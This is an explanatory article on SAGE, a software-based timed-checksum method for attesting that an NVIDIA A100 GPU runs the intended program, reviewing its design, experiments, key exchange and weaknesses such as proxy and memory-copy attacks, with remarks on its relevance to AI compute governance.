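# SAGE: Software-Based Attestation of GPU Programs and Its Use in AI Compute Governance

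## What software-based attestation is and what SAGE assumes

SAGE is a method for checking that a graphics processing unit (GPU) is running the program its user sent, even when the other software on the machine may be hostile. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), from ETH Zürich and KAUST in Saudi Arabia, presented it at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference. They built it for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from the Ampere generation, and published their code. The GPU needs no security hardware. A small program on it computes a checksum over its own code within a strict time limit, and a trusted program on the host CPU checks that the checksum is correct and arrived in time.

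SAGE is meant for users in fields such as healthcare and financial modelling who run code and data on a GPU and want both to stay secret and unaltered. The paper does not discuss AI governance, but it is relevant to policy proposals that would require AI chips to prove facts about their own use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) cites proposals that would require controlled chips to prove they run only in approved countries, and notes that these often rely on security hardware inside the chip. A method that doesn't need this hardware could in principle work on chips that lack it.

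### Trust from a key and trust from a clock

Attestation means giving another party evidence of what code a device is running. Malware that controls a device also controls what the device reports about itself, so the other party can't rely on the report unless some component is trustworthy. Engineers call this component the root of trust.

The root of trust is usually a secret key in hardware. *Externally Verifiable Code Execution*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the standard example, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM is a tamper-resistant chip beside the CPU. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of a program, stores it in a protected register and, on request, signs it with a private key. The verifier, the party checking the evidence, holds a certificate for the matching public key and compares the hash with the one it expects. This works only if the key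 stays secret and whoever vouches for it is honest.

Software-based attestation relies on the verifier knowing how fast the device is, instead of on a secret key. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called the challenge. The device runs a program that computes a checksum over the program's own instructions, starting from that number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. An attacker who has altered the program could keep an intact copy elsewhere in memory and compute the checksum from the copy. But redirecting the reads takes extra instructions, which delay the answer. A correct answer that arrives on time is therefore evidence that the program is intact.

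*SWATT* (Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues, 2004) applied this idea to embedded devices. Its checksum read memory in a pseudo-random order, so malware had to check whether each read touched a location it had altered. But the checksum covered the whole memory, which Ivanov and colleagues note becomes prohibitively slow on machines with a lot of memory.

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) narrowed the checksum to one small program, the verification function, on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon. If the check passes, the verifier has a dynamic root of trust, which is a small piece of code known to be unmodified on an untrusted machine that is already running. The verification function then hashes a larger program, reports the hash and starts that program with interrupts off, so that no other software can intervene. SAGE applies this scheme to a GPU. Adrian Perrig is an author of all three papers.

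Pioneer's measurements give a feel for the margins involved. The cheapest attack its authors found added two shift instructions, which cost 0.6 clock cycles per pass through the checksum loop. They also granted the attacker a head start of 0.2516 milliseconds, almost all of it for a network that delivers messages instantly. The head start is fixed while the attacker's loss grows with every pass, so the verifier only has to demand enough passes, n:

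n > c × a / o

Here c is the processor's clock speed, a the head start in seconds and o the attacker's overhead in cycles per pass. At 2.8 GHz the formula gives about 1.17 million passes. The researchers set the number at 1.25 million, then doubled it to allow for variation in network delay. With 2.5 million passes, the attack adds about half a millisecond to a run of roughly 49 milliseconds. This was enough for the verifier to catch every forged checksum in two-hour trials at two points on a local network. At the second point it also rejected 5 of 60 honest checksums, which the researchers attributed to a poor estimate of the network delay.

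The scheme has two weaknesses, and SAGE inherits both. If someone finds a faster way to compute the same checksum, the time saved can offset the delay that tampering adds. Pioneer describes proving that no faster way exists as an open problem. The device could also mount a proxy attack, passing the challenge to a faster computer and returning that computer's answer. Pioneer rules this out by assuming that the verifier would notice the device contacting anyone else. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues criticised earlier software techniques for lacking concrete security guarantees, though they also thought security co-processors too expensive for cheap embedded devices.

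Later work partly answers the criticism. In 2019, Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo published a family of polynomial checksums with provably optimal running time. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) uses polynomial challenges on an ordinary ARM processor, where malware has to move into slower off-chip memory and the delay reveals it. Nobody had applied these proofs to GPUs when SAGE appeared. Ivanov and colleagues mention the Gligor and Woo method as a route to provable guarantees but leave it to future work.

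### The GPU facts that matter

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. The host CPU copies the kernel into the GPU's memory and sends a launch command over the PCIe bus, which adds about 500 nanoseconds of delay. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, points out that the GPU's runtime software never checks whether the kernel it dispatches is the intended one. Whoever controls the host's software can therefore replace the kernel with another.

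The A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with separate units for integer and floating-point arithmetic. An SM handles threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at once. Many warps share an SM. When one is waiting for data, the scheduler gives the arithmetic units to another, which keeps the hardware busy. This scheduling can also help an attacker defeat a timed checksum, because an attacker's instruction could run whenever the checksum leaves the units idle, without adding to the measured time.

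Storage gets slower with distance from the arithmetic units. Each SM has 256 KB of registers, with a latency of about 4 clock cycles, and 192 KB of combined cache and shared memory, with a latency of about 30 cycles. The SMs share a 40 MB cache. A read from device memory, which is farther away, can take 250 to 500 cycles. A program that runs out of registers spills into shared memory and slows down measurably. Separate caches hold recently used instructions. NVIDIA GPUs do not mark memory as executable or non-executable, so a program can write data into memory and then run it as code.

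### SAGE's system and its attacker

The external challenger is the party that wants assurance, and may be far away. The verifier is a program on the host CPU that runs inside an SGX enclave, an area that certain Intel processors shield from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Such an area is generally called a trusted execution environment (TEE). SAGE's verification function runs on the GPU.

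The challenger first attests the enclave. The enclave then loads the verification function onto the GPU, sends it a challenge and starts timing the response. The enclave computes the correct checksum itself and compares it with the one the GPU returns. If the checksums match and the response arrives within the time limit, the enclave and the GPU establish a shared secret key, and the verification function launches the user's kernel.

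Putting the verifier inside the machine removes most of Pioneer's problem with network delay, since the delay on the bus is 500 nanoseconds, compared with the quarter of a millisecond Pioneer allowed for a local network. But the challenger trusts the verifier only because of Intel's hardware, so the system is "software-only" just on the GPU side. Ivanov and colleagues cite the deprecation of SGX as an example of vendors retiring a security technology under attack. They name SGX as one way to host the verifier, and another CPU enclave could presumably take its place.

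SAGE's guarantees hold only if the hardware and firmware of both the CPU and GPU are sound, along with everything SGX relies on. The verifier must also know the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory architecture and clock speed to tell how long an honest checksum should take. SAGE assumes that software cannot alter this configuration, but *Externally Verifiable Code Execution* lists overclocking and automatic changes of clock speed among the problems still to solve for Pioneer.

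Within those limits, the attacker has administrator rights and can rewrite the operating system and the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. He can read or change the memory of any unprotected program, alter commands and data on their way to the GPU, and inject his own traffic between the CPU and GPU. He can also access the GPU's memory from the CPU and run malicious kernels on the GPU.

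Ivanov and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the CPU package and side-channel attacks on SGX, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing. They also exclude denial of service, which is reasonable because an administrator can always refuse to run a job. Finally, they exclude undocumented GPU features, which they regard as the manufacturer's responsibility. The significance of this last exclusion is hard to judge because NVIDIA publishes so little about the A100's native instructions that the researchers had to decode the format themselves, and outsiders have no good way of knowing what else the chip can do.

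Lindenmeier and colleagues classify SAGE as a static check made when the code is loaded. An untampered kernel can still contain a memory bug that malicious input exploits while the kernel runs, and other researchers have demonstrated this attack on GPUs.

SAGE's most important assumption is that the attacker is a remote intruder who can change only software. Ivanov and colleagues think the verifier can realistically know the hardware configuration if the user, or a cloud provider the user trusts, controls the hardware. This places the machine's owner on the defender's side, which is not a safe assumption when the owner is the party being inspected.

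### Why use software, and what hardware offers in 2026

Ivanov and colleagues give three reasons for using a software method. It works on GPUs that have no hardware support for trusted execution. It does not depend on secrets embedded in the GPU, which matters because attackers have extracted such secrets from hardware before. It can also back up a hardware scheme, and they argue that the guarantees then hold as long as either method is secure. That argument somewhat overstates the security of SAGE as built, because breaking SGX would also compromise the verifier.

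Pioneer gives ease of repair as a further reason to use software. A flawed software checksum can be replaced with a new version. When cryptographers broke the collision resistance of SHA-1, the hash function used in TPMs, the only fix for deployed machines was to replace the chip.

In July 2023, the month of the SAGE conference, NVIDIA opened early access to a hardware alternative it calls confidential computing, which runs GPU work inside a hardware-protected environment. The first GPU to support it was the H100, from the Hopper generation that followed Ampere. General availability came with version 12.4 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* now list several Hopper models and show general availability for the newer Blackwell B200, with one GPU per protected virtual machine.

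The A100 lacks the full feature. According to NVIDIA, the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and countermeasures against fault injection, but a root of trust on the chip came only with Hopper. NVIDIA tried a partial version on Ampere that kept data secret but did not hide code or protect the integrity of code or data.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how a Hopper GPU attests itself, using driver code, patents and intercepted messages because most of the design is proprietary. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU signs its report with the attestation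 key, and the identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A chain of further certificates links the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate. A verifier in a protected virtual machine on the CPU validates this chain, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

A valid report shows that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware and configuration match NVIDIA's references. It does not identify the user's kernel, which comes from the protected virtual machine, so the challenger must also attest that machine. The attacker in NVIDIA's model is stronger than the one in SAGE's. Gu and colleagues include people with physical access to the host, who may rewrite the GPU's firmware or detach the card. They exclude denial of service and sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package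 to probe it.

Even in 2026, many users cannot get such a report. Alpay and Alpay observe that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation cards, give ordinary tenants no access to vendor attestation. Their substitute uses timing to identify the chip and gives no evidence about the code running on it. It measures how long each SM takes to reach different parts of memory and treats the pattern as the chip's fingerprint. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the median jitter was 0.09 clock cycles, and the fingerprints separated that card from a second one without error. The two cards were different products, so Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research to support telling apart two chips of the same model.

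## The timed checksum and how well it detects tampering

### One run, step by step

The verification function sits at the start of a buffer in the GPU's memory, and pseudo-random values fill the rest. The enclave sends 108 challenges, one for each SM, to rule out precomputed answers.

Each SM uses its challenge as a seed to fill its threads' registers with pseudo-random values. Each SM runs two blocks of 1,024 threads, for a total of 221,184 threads on the GPU. Each thread gets 32 registers, so the threads together use every register on the chip. An attacker's program would therefore have to take resources from the checksum, which would slow the checksum down.

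Every thread keeps its own running checksum, C, and repeats a loop that Ivanov and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

1. Read a 32-bit word, D, from the address data_ptr + (4C mod data_size), where data_ptr is the start of the buffer and data_size its length.
2. While the read is under way, do filler arithmetic on other registers, alternating between X += X << N and X += X >> N. The symbols << N and >> N mean shifting the binary digits of X by N places to the left or right.
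3. Add the word to the checksum: C += D.
4. Take a new value of N from the current checksum, write it into one of the loop's own instructions, and run that instruction: C += C >> N.

The address in step 1 depends on C, so the reads jump around the buffer unpredictably and an attacker has to check every read, as in SWATT.

The filler arithmetic keeps the GPU busy during the long wait for device memory, when an attacker could otherwise run extra instructions without lengthening the checksum's runtime. Left shifts go to the floating-point pipeline, which also handles integer multiplication, and right shifts go to the integer pipeline. Each pipeline accepts a new instruction every two cycles, so alternating between them keeps both busy.

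Ivanov and colleagues give a rule for how much filler the loop needs. An SM holds up to 64 warps and can run four of them in any cycle, so each warp only has to be ready one cycle in 16. Waiting time stays hidden as long as

Y ≤ X × (64/4 − 1) = 15X

Here X is the number of useful cycles in a thread's code, and Y is the number of cycles the thread spends waiting. A read that waits 250 cycles therefore needs at least 17 useful instructions alongside it.

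An attacker could also save time by writing out several passes of the loop in a row, which removes the jumps between them without changing the checksum. SAGE already does this, up to the point where a longer loop would no longer fit in the instruction cache.

When the loop ends, the GPU adds up the threads' checksums. It adds them first within each warp, using registers, then within each block, using shared memory, and finally across all 216 blocks, using device memory. The result is a single 32-bit number, which a blind guess would match about once in 4.3 billion tries.

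### Decoding NVIDIA's instruction format

The untampered checksum has to run as fast as the chip allows, but NVIDIA's tools do not produce code that fast. The compiler translates a program into PTX, a documented intermediate language, and then into SASS, the GPU's native instructions. Programmers have no control over the translation into SASS.

Ivanov and colleagues worked out the undocumented SASS format by running NVIDIA's disassembler on handmade samples and on code from NVIDIA's libraries. Each instruction is 128 bits long, including scheduling details such as how many cycles to wait before the next one. They built a tool that writes native instructions directly, and their checksum ran about 230% faster than the same code written in PTX and compiled at the highest optimisation level. The self-modifying step also depends on knowing the format, since the program must overwrite exactly the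 bits that hold N.

Outsiders still have to find such details by experiment. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) used reverse engineering to establish how recent GPUs choose the next warp to run and how they fetch instructions. SAGE is also fragile because it depends on undocumented behaviour. On their code page, Ivanov and colleagues say that the system needs CUDA 11 and warn that CUDA 12 can produce run times that differ from the expected ones, which is a serious problem for a method that detects tampering by run time.

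### Memory copies and code that rewrites itself

An attacker who keeps a complete clean copy of the verification function can get around unpredictable reads with a memory copy attack, in which the GPU runs an altered function while the checksum reads the clean one. The attacker can put the altered function in the expected place and the clean copy elsewhere, put the clean copy in the expected place and the altered function elsewhere, or move both. To catch all these variants, the checksum has to depend on both where the GPU reads and which code it is running.

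In the 2022 preprint of the paper, Ivanov and colleagues explain that including the address of the running code in the checksum is not enough to detect tampering. The A100 has an instruction that supplies this address, but an attacker could replace it with one that loads the expected address as a constant, which takes no longer.

SAGE uses self-modifying code, which changes a value N in its own instructions as it runs. The GPU has to execute the code with the new N to get the right checksum, and the checksum also reads the memory that holds N. An attacker who runs one copy of the code and computes the checksum over another must write each new N to both copies, and the second write takes time. Moving the whole function to a new address without altering it is harmless, because the GPU still runs the right code.

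The first attempt at this failed because the GPU kept running the old version of the rewritten instruction from its instruction cache, according to slides from a conference talk by Ivanov and colleagues. The A100 has no command that lets programs clear this cache, so a program can remove the old version only by pushing it out with other instructions. The cache holds 128 KB, so the researchers enlarged the loop from 428 instructions to 8,342, which take up slightly more than that.

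### The four experiments

The paper reports four versions of the checksum. The last two rows of the table give the time the CPU needs to compute the expected answer.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reference version | Simulated attack | Self-modifying code | Self-modifying code with an inner loop |
| Instructions in main loop | 428 | 429 | 8,342 | 8,342 |
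| Passes through main loop | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inner loop | None | None | None | 216 instructions, 5,000 passes |
| Average GPU time | 0.4941 s | 0.4977 s | 0.1309 s | 12.40 s |
| Share of peak GPU performance | 99% | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| CPU time, AMD | 21.6 s | 21.6 s | 9.99 s | 497 s |
| CPU time, Intel | 102 s | 102 s | 47.0 s | 2,337 s |

Experiments 1 and 2 test whether the verifier can detect a single added instruction. Over 100 runs, the honest checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

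0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

The researchers then added one instruction that does nothing (a NOP). The minimum run time rose to 0.4966 seconds, which is 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. If run times without tampering follow a normal distribution, about 0.5% of them also exceed the limit, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

The researchers conclude from this that nobody can insert an instruction without a detectable delay, but the evidence does not fully support that claim. They describe the minimum as "averaged over 100 runs", so it is unclear whether every tampered run exceeded the limit. Even if all of them did, 100 runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

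The added instruction also caused a surprisingly long delay. One instruction in 428 should lengthen the run by about 1.2 milliseconds, but the average rose by 3.6 milliseconds, perhaps because the NOP disrupted the careful alternation between the two pipelines. An attacker who found a place where an added instruction caused only a proportional delay would finish in about 0.4953 seconds on average, well within the limit. The verifier could respond by requiring more passes, as in Pioneer, because random variation usually grows more slowly than the attacker's delay.

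A bigger problem is that the one-instruction result comes from a version without self-modifying code, which leaves that version open to memory copy attacks. Experiment 3 adds self-modifying code, and GPU use falls to 75%. The larger loop no longer fits in the cache, so each warp waits an average of 14.1 cycles for its next instruction. It is hard to say how much of the idle 25% an attacker could use, because the attacker's instructions would have to go through the same congested cache.

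The larger loop also makes added instructions harder to detect, as Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge. By simple proportion, one extra instruction in 8,342 adds about 16 microseconds to the run. The paper reports no standard deviation for this version and no simulated attack on it. If run times varied by the same percentage as in experiment 1, an attacker could add about 38 instructions without exceeding the time limit.

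The defence against memory copies has the same weakness. The loop, as the slides show it, rewrites N once per pass, so an attacker has to make a second write only 1,000 times in the whole run. If each write takes a few instructions, the delay would probably be too small to detect.

Experiment 4 brings GPU use back to 100% with a small inner loop that runs 5,000 times between rewrites. An instruction added to the inner loop would be easy to detect, because it would be one instruction in 216. But the code still rewrites itself only 1,000 times, in a run about 95 times as long, so the attacker's second writes would be even harder to detect. The CPU also has to repeat far more arithmetic to check the answer, which takes more than eight minutes on the AMD processor and 39 minutes on the Intel one, the machine that supports SGX. The enclave chooses the challenge, so it could compute the answer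 before sending the challenge, but this would shorten the wait without reducing the work.

The measurements don't support the abstract's claim that SAGE is "already practical today" for the complete design. The version that is fast and sensitive lacks the defence against memory copies, and Ivanov and colleagues themselves consider the check in experiment 4 too long to be practical. The check in experiment 3 is quick enough, but nobody has shown that it would catch a realistic attack.

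The SAGE paper suggests that NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache. The loop could then be small and still rewrite itself. According to the paper, this should need little or no hardware change, because a similar instruction already exists for the data cache. This is plausible, but no one outside NVIDIA can test it. If it did require new hardware, it would not help the A100s already in use.

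### How much of the code the checksum reads

The reads are random, so a run could miss a word that an attacker has changed. Ivanov and colleagues calculate the chance that 2,500,000 reads all miss a given word among 524,288:

(1 − 1/524288)^2500000 = 0.0085

An attacker who changed a single word would escape detection about once in 118 attempts. The paper calls this chance negligible, but it is high for a security check. The chance drops quickly if the attacker changes more words, to about one in 14,000 for two words. The 2022 preprint also called a figure of 0.082 negligible, though the formula printed there gives 0.148.

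It is also unclear what the calculation describes. Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the checked region as 524,288 bytes, which is only 131,072 words. For a region of that size, the chance of missing a word falls to about 5 in a billion. The number of reads also doesn't match the number of passes in any of the experiments, though it would fit experiment 1 if each pass contained 25 reads, or one for every 17 instructions.

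In that case, the 2,500,000 reads are from a single thread. The paper doesn't say how the reads of different threads combine, but all 221,184 threads contribute to the final sum, and if even one reads an altered word, the sum is almost certain to change. If the threads read independently, the chance that they all miss a word is practically zero, so the real system's coverage is probably much better than the published figure.

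### A speed limit without a proof

All these results assume that no one can compute the checksum with less work. The preprint argued that the steps "cannot be optimized further" because the code already reaches the GPU's peak performance. This does not follow, because a GPU can run at peak performance on a calculation that a shorter one could replace. The 2023 paper drops the argument and says that security depends on whether a faster sequence of instructions exists.

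The filler arithmetic might allow shortcuts. Shifting X left by a places and adding the result to X is the same as multiplying X by 1 + 2^a. Two such steps, with shifts of a and b, therefore equal one multiplication by (1 + 2^a)(1 + 2^b), which the GPU can do in a single instruction. In the sample sequence on the slides, one register undergoes two left shifts with no other change in between. This is only a sketch, and the real code may mix in right shifts, which do not combine so simply. Ivanov and colleagues expect that shortcuts exist for long sequences and for badly chosen shifts. They break up the sequences with memory reads, so that a shortcut should add more time than it saves.

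Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, replaced this kind of judgement with a proof. Their checksum treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial:

(v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d mod p

Each v is a word of memory, p is a prime number, and x is a random number from the verifier. The device computes the values s from k further random numbers, which fill its registers, and combines these values with the memory words by bitwise XOR (⊕). It evaluates the polynomial by Horner's rule, repeatedly multiplying a running total by x and adding the next coefficient.

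Gligor and Woo proved that no program can do this with fewer than k + 22 words of storage or in fewer than (6k − 4) × 6d steps, except with probability at most 3/p, which is about one in 700 million for 32-bit words. The proof applies to an abstract computer with a realistic instruction set, and it covers attackers who change the program after seeing the challenge.

A checksum with a proven minimum running time still needs precise timing. Gligor and Woo note that earlier systems allowed 0.2% to 2.6% of extra time for random variation, and that attackers can use this allowance. SAGE's limit in experiment 1 allows about 0.5%. Gligor and Woo also recommend switching off or clearing the caches before the test, because an attacker who loads the right data beforehand can finish faster than expected. On their ARM test board, the checksum ran 53 times slower with both caches off. With the caches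 on, it took close to 700 seconds for 512 MB of memory, about 6% less time than the fastest Pioneer run on the same hardware.

In *TrustCheckpoints*, Friedrich Doku and Peter Dinda built a prototype on this basis that checks 192 KB of on-chip memory on an ARM Cortex-A53 processor by reading all of it 500 times in random order. The check takes 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Relative to run time, SAGE's standard deviation is more than 90 times larger. An attack that moved one word per pass to ordinary memory added about 4 milliseconds, and one that used a faster hiding place added about 1 millisecond. The verifier detected both attacks in all 50 runs of each, though one of the three statistical tests raised false alarms in 9% of cases.

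This precision requires strict control of the machine. Doku and Dinda fix the processor's clock speed, disable interrupts and measure time with a separate trusted microcontroller. Their method is also slow for large memories, taking about 28 minutes for a single pass over the board's 4 GB.

Extending the proof to a GPU would take new mathematics. Each step of Horner's rule depends on the one before, while a GPU gets its speed from running thousands of threads at once. Each thread could evaluate its own polynomial, but an attacker might then save time by sharing intermediate results between threads, and a proof would have to rule this out. Gligor and Woo also leave floating-point instructions out of their model because these are usually slower than integer ones for this kind of calculation. That assumption would need rechecking on an A100, which has many units built for fast floating-point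 and matrix arithmetic.

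## From a passed check to a protected GPU program

A correct checksum that arrives on time shows that the GPU was running the right verification function at that moment. The attacker still controls the bus between the CPU and the GPU, so the enclave also needs a way to tell the function's later messages from forgeries. SAGE builds a key exchange into the timed check and then uses the resulting key to protect the user's code and data.

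### Turning the checksum into a key

Two parties can agree on a secret over an open line with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. One picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, and the other picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p, where g and p are public. Both can then compute g^(ab) mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work out. However, an attacker who controls the line can replace both messages with his own and share a key with each party. The usual defence is to sign the messages, but SAGE cannot rely on the GPU having a secret key to sign with.

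*SAKE* (Seshadri, Luk and Perrig, 2008) addressed this problem for neighbouring nodes in a sensor network, which also start without shared secrets. Its protocol treats the checksum as a short-lived secret, because for a brief time no outsider can have computed it. Ivanov and colleagues used their own checksum in the protocol and made the enclave the only challenger, whereas in *SAKE* the nodes challenge each other.

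The protocol uses a hash function H (SHA-256), which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Someone who sends H(x) is committed to x and can reveal it later. It also uses message authentication codes. MAC_key(m) is a short tag on the message m that only someone who knows the key can compute. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The enclave picks a random a and computes v₀ = g^a mod p, v₁ = H(v₀) and v₂ = H(v₁). It sends v₂ and starts the clock.
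2. The GPU uses v₂ as the challenge and computes the checksum c. It picks a random r and computes w₀ = H(c ‖ r), w₁ = H(w₀) and w₂ = H(w₁), where ‖ means joining two values end to end. It sends w₂ and MAC_c(w₂). The enclave stops the clock and aborts if the reply is late.
3. The enclave sends v₁. The GPU, which has meanwhile picked a random b and computed k = g^b mod p, sends w₁, k and MAC_w₀(k).
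4. The enclave sends v₀, and the GPU sends r.

Each side checks that the values it receives fit the other side's hash chain. Once the enclave has r, it can compute w₀ from r and its own copy of c, and check the tag on k that arrived one message earlier. Both sides then compute the same key:

k^a = v₀^b = g^(ab) mod p

An attacker who reads v₂ from the bus can also compute c, but if he finishes after the GPU has replied, the enclave has already accepted w₂. To pass off his own k, he would need w₀, which depends on r, and the GPU sends r only after the enclave has received k. The checksum therefore has to stay secret only until the GPU's first reply. Replacing v₂ doesn't help him, because the GPU would then compute the wrong checksum.

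The 2022 preprint gives w₂ instead of w₀ as the key for the tag on k. Since w₂ has already been sent over the bus unencrypted, an attacker could replace k and compute a valid tag for the replacement. This may have been a misprint, and the 2023 paper corrects it.

If c is just the 32-bit checksum, it makes a very short key. An attacker who intercepts the GPU's first reply could try the 4.3 billion possible values until one produces the right tag, and then substitute his own hash chain. But he would have to finish within the slack in the time limit, which was 2.25 milliseconds in experiment 1. Testing every value in that time would require nearly two trillion trials per second, far more than the host's CPU can perform.

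### Random numbers from memory races

The GPU has to generate r and b itself. The attacker knows all the code on the GPU and sees everything the enclave sends, so he could reproduce any number the GPU computed from those inputs. With r he could forge k, and with b he could compute the final key.

Some researchers obtain random values from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Ivanov and colleagues rejected these methods because they require resetting the GPU or depend on settings the attacker may control, such as the supply voltage. SAGE instead uses race conditions, in which many threads access the same variables at once and the unpredictable order of their accesses flips bits. This yields 4 kB of random data per second, so 256 bits take about 8 milliseconds.

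The output passed three standard sets of statistical tests, one of which measured 7.999996 bits of entropy per byte. Such tests detect patterns, but they cannot rule out that an attacker could predict or influence the numbers. A good deterministic generator would also pass them. The paper reports no test in which an attacker tried to disturb the races, for instance by keeping the memory busy.

When the GPU generates r also matters. If it does so between receiving v₂ and replying, the time limit must include 8 milliseconds for this step. An altered function could skip the step by using a fixed r, and use the time to forge the checksum. The enclave could not detect this, because it cannot distinguish a random r from a fixed one. Generating r before the challenge avoids this problem, but the GPU must then store r while the attacker may still be able to read its memory. The paper does not discuss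 this choice.

### What the Tamarin proof covers

Ivanov and colleagues verified the modified protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist. They proved that the key stays secret and is unique to each run. They also proved weak agreement and recent aliveness. Weak agreement means that when one side completes a run, the other side was running the protocol with it. Recent aliveness means that the other side was active during that run.

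The proof assumes that the checksum is a short-lived secret. The model represents this by sending the GPU's first reply over a single-use channel that no attacker can forge. The proof therefore shows that the later messages are sound if the timed check works, but it gives no evidence that the check works.

### Proxy attacks

A proxy attack, in which another GPU computes the checksum, breaks this assumption. If the attacker receives c in time, he can choose his own r and b and complete the exchange in place of the GPU being checked. The enclave would then encrypt the user's code and data with a key that the attacker holds.

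When a machine has several GPUs, Ivanov and colleagues propose attesting them from most to least powerful and maintaining each root of trust along the way. No unchecked GPU can then be faster than the one under test. In the preprint, they add that the order doesn't matter if the GPUs are identical, because none gives the attacker a speed advantage.

But the attacker doesn't need an advantage, because a second, identical A100 computes the checksum just as fast. Passing the messages over the bus adds about a microsecond, far less than the 2.25 milliseconds of slack. A server with eight A100s would be open to this attack while the first one is being tested. One remedy would be to challenge all the GPUs at once, so that each is busy with its own checksum.

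For a GPU in another machine, the paper relies on network delay and recommends adjusting the number of passes until the delay exceeds the detection threshold. It gives no formula, but one follows from comparing the two times. Let T be the honest run time, s the speed of the proxy relative to the tested GPU, and d the round-trip network delay. The proxy's answer arrives after T/s + d, and the enclave accepts answers until T + slack. It therefore detects the proxy if

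d > T(1 − 1/s) + slack

In experiment 1, T is 0.494 seconds. A proxy that is 10% faster (s = 1.1) saves about 45 milliseconds, so detecting it requires a round trip of more than about 47 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre can travel roughly 4,700 kilometres and back in that time, so a proxy much closer than this could escape detection. If the proxy is twice as fast, the round trip must exceed 249 milliseconds. Someone with faster chips in the same data centre would easily stay below either limit.

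A shorter checksum lowers the threshold. With a tenth of the passes, the proxy that is 10% faster saves only 4.5 milliseconds. But the delay from tampering also falls to a tenth, while random variation usually shrinks more slowly. The instruction that added 3.6 milliseconds in experiment 2 would add 0.36 milliseconds. If the variation falls with the square root of the run time, the slack would be about 0.71 milliseconds, so the added instruction would usually go unnoticed.

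In the preprint, the enclave sends a series of challenges, which could ease this conflict. Over ten short runs, a proxy incurs the network delay ten times, and the delays from an added instruction still total 3.6 milliseconds. This works only if the attacker cannot run the clean function nine times and switch to an altered one for the tenth.

Alpay and Alpay address the related question of whether a rented job has moved to another chip. They combine a GPU's timing fingerprint with its approximate network location. To stop a proxy, the same run would have to produce both the fingerprint and the checksum. Otherwise the rented GPU could supply the fingerprint while the proxy supplied the checksum.

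### Loading and launching the user's kernel

After the key exchange, the verification function acts as a trusted loader. According to the preprint, the function computes a SHA-256 hash of the user's kernel together with a fresh random value from the enclave, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The enclave compares the result with the hash it expects.

An attacker could still try to swap the kernel between the check and the launch. If the verification function ended before the user's kernel launched, the GPU's scheduler might start a queued malicious kernel. SAGE avoids this by launching the user's kernel from inside the verification function.

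From then on, the GPU accepts only commands that carry a valid tag made with the shared key. These commands allocate memory, transfer code or data, run code, or exit. Sequence numbers stop an attacker from reusing old messages. The user can encrypt the data or only authenticate it. According to the preprint, data that needs only authentication can go to the GPU while the enclave is still checking the checksum, but secret data must wait for the result.

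If a user's kernel leaves part of the GPU idle, an attacker can run another kernel there. In the preprint, the verification function retained the spare threads, and the user's kernel synchronised all its threads in a way that would deadlock if a second kernel were running. The 2023 paper instead requires users to write kernels that fully occupy the GPU, which is demanding for ordinary software.

### Who can read the GPU's memory

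Encryption protects the data on the bus, but the GPU has to decrypt it before use and keep it in memory unencrypted. SAGE allocates this memory by calling malloc() from code on the GPU, instead of the usual cudaMalloc() from the CPU. According to Ivanov and colleagues, CUDA guarantees that programs on the CPU cannot access such memory through the CUDA runtime or driver API. They conclude that even an attacker with root access to the operating system cannot read it.

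This conclusion is too strong. The guarantee limits what CUDA's own functions will do, but an attacker who has rewritten the driver does not have to respect those limits. Other kernels can also use the memory. An example in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* shows later kernels changing and printing data in a buffer that an earlier kernel allocated. Rust's documentation confirms that any CUDA thread can use such memory, even one from a later launch.

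Those kernels normally share a context, the memory and other resources that CUDA assigns to a program. But in SAGE's threat model, the attacker can connect a victim's context to his own command channel. Ivanov and colleagues also write in the preprint that current GPUs do not isolate contexts from each other.

The SAGE preprint, conference slides and 2023 paper are inconsistent about whether the user must trust the GPU driver. The preprint and slides include the driver and the CUDA runtime in the trusted base, the components that must be sound for the guarantees to hold. The preprint adds that neither runs inside the SGX enclave and suggests moving an open-source driver into it as future work. The 2023 paper leaves both out of the trusted base and assumes the attacker fully controls the host's software, which would normally include the driver.

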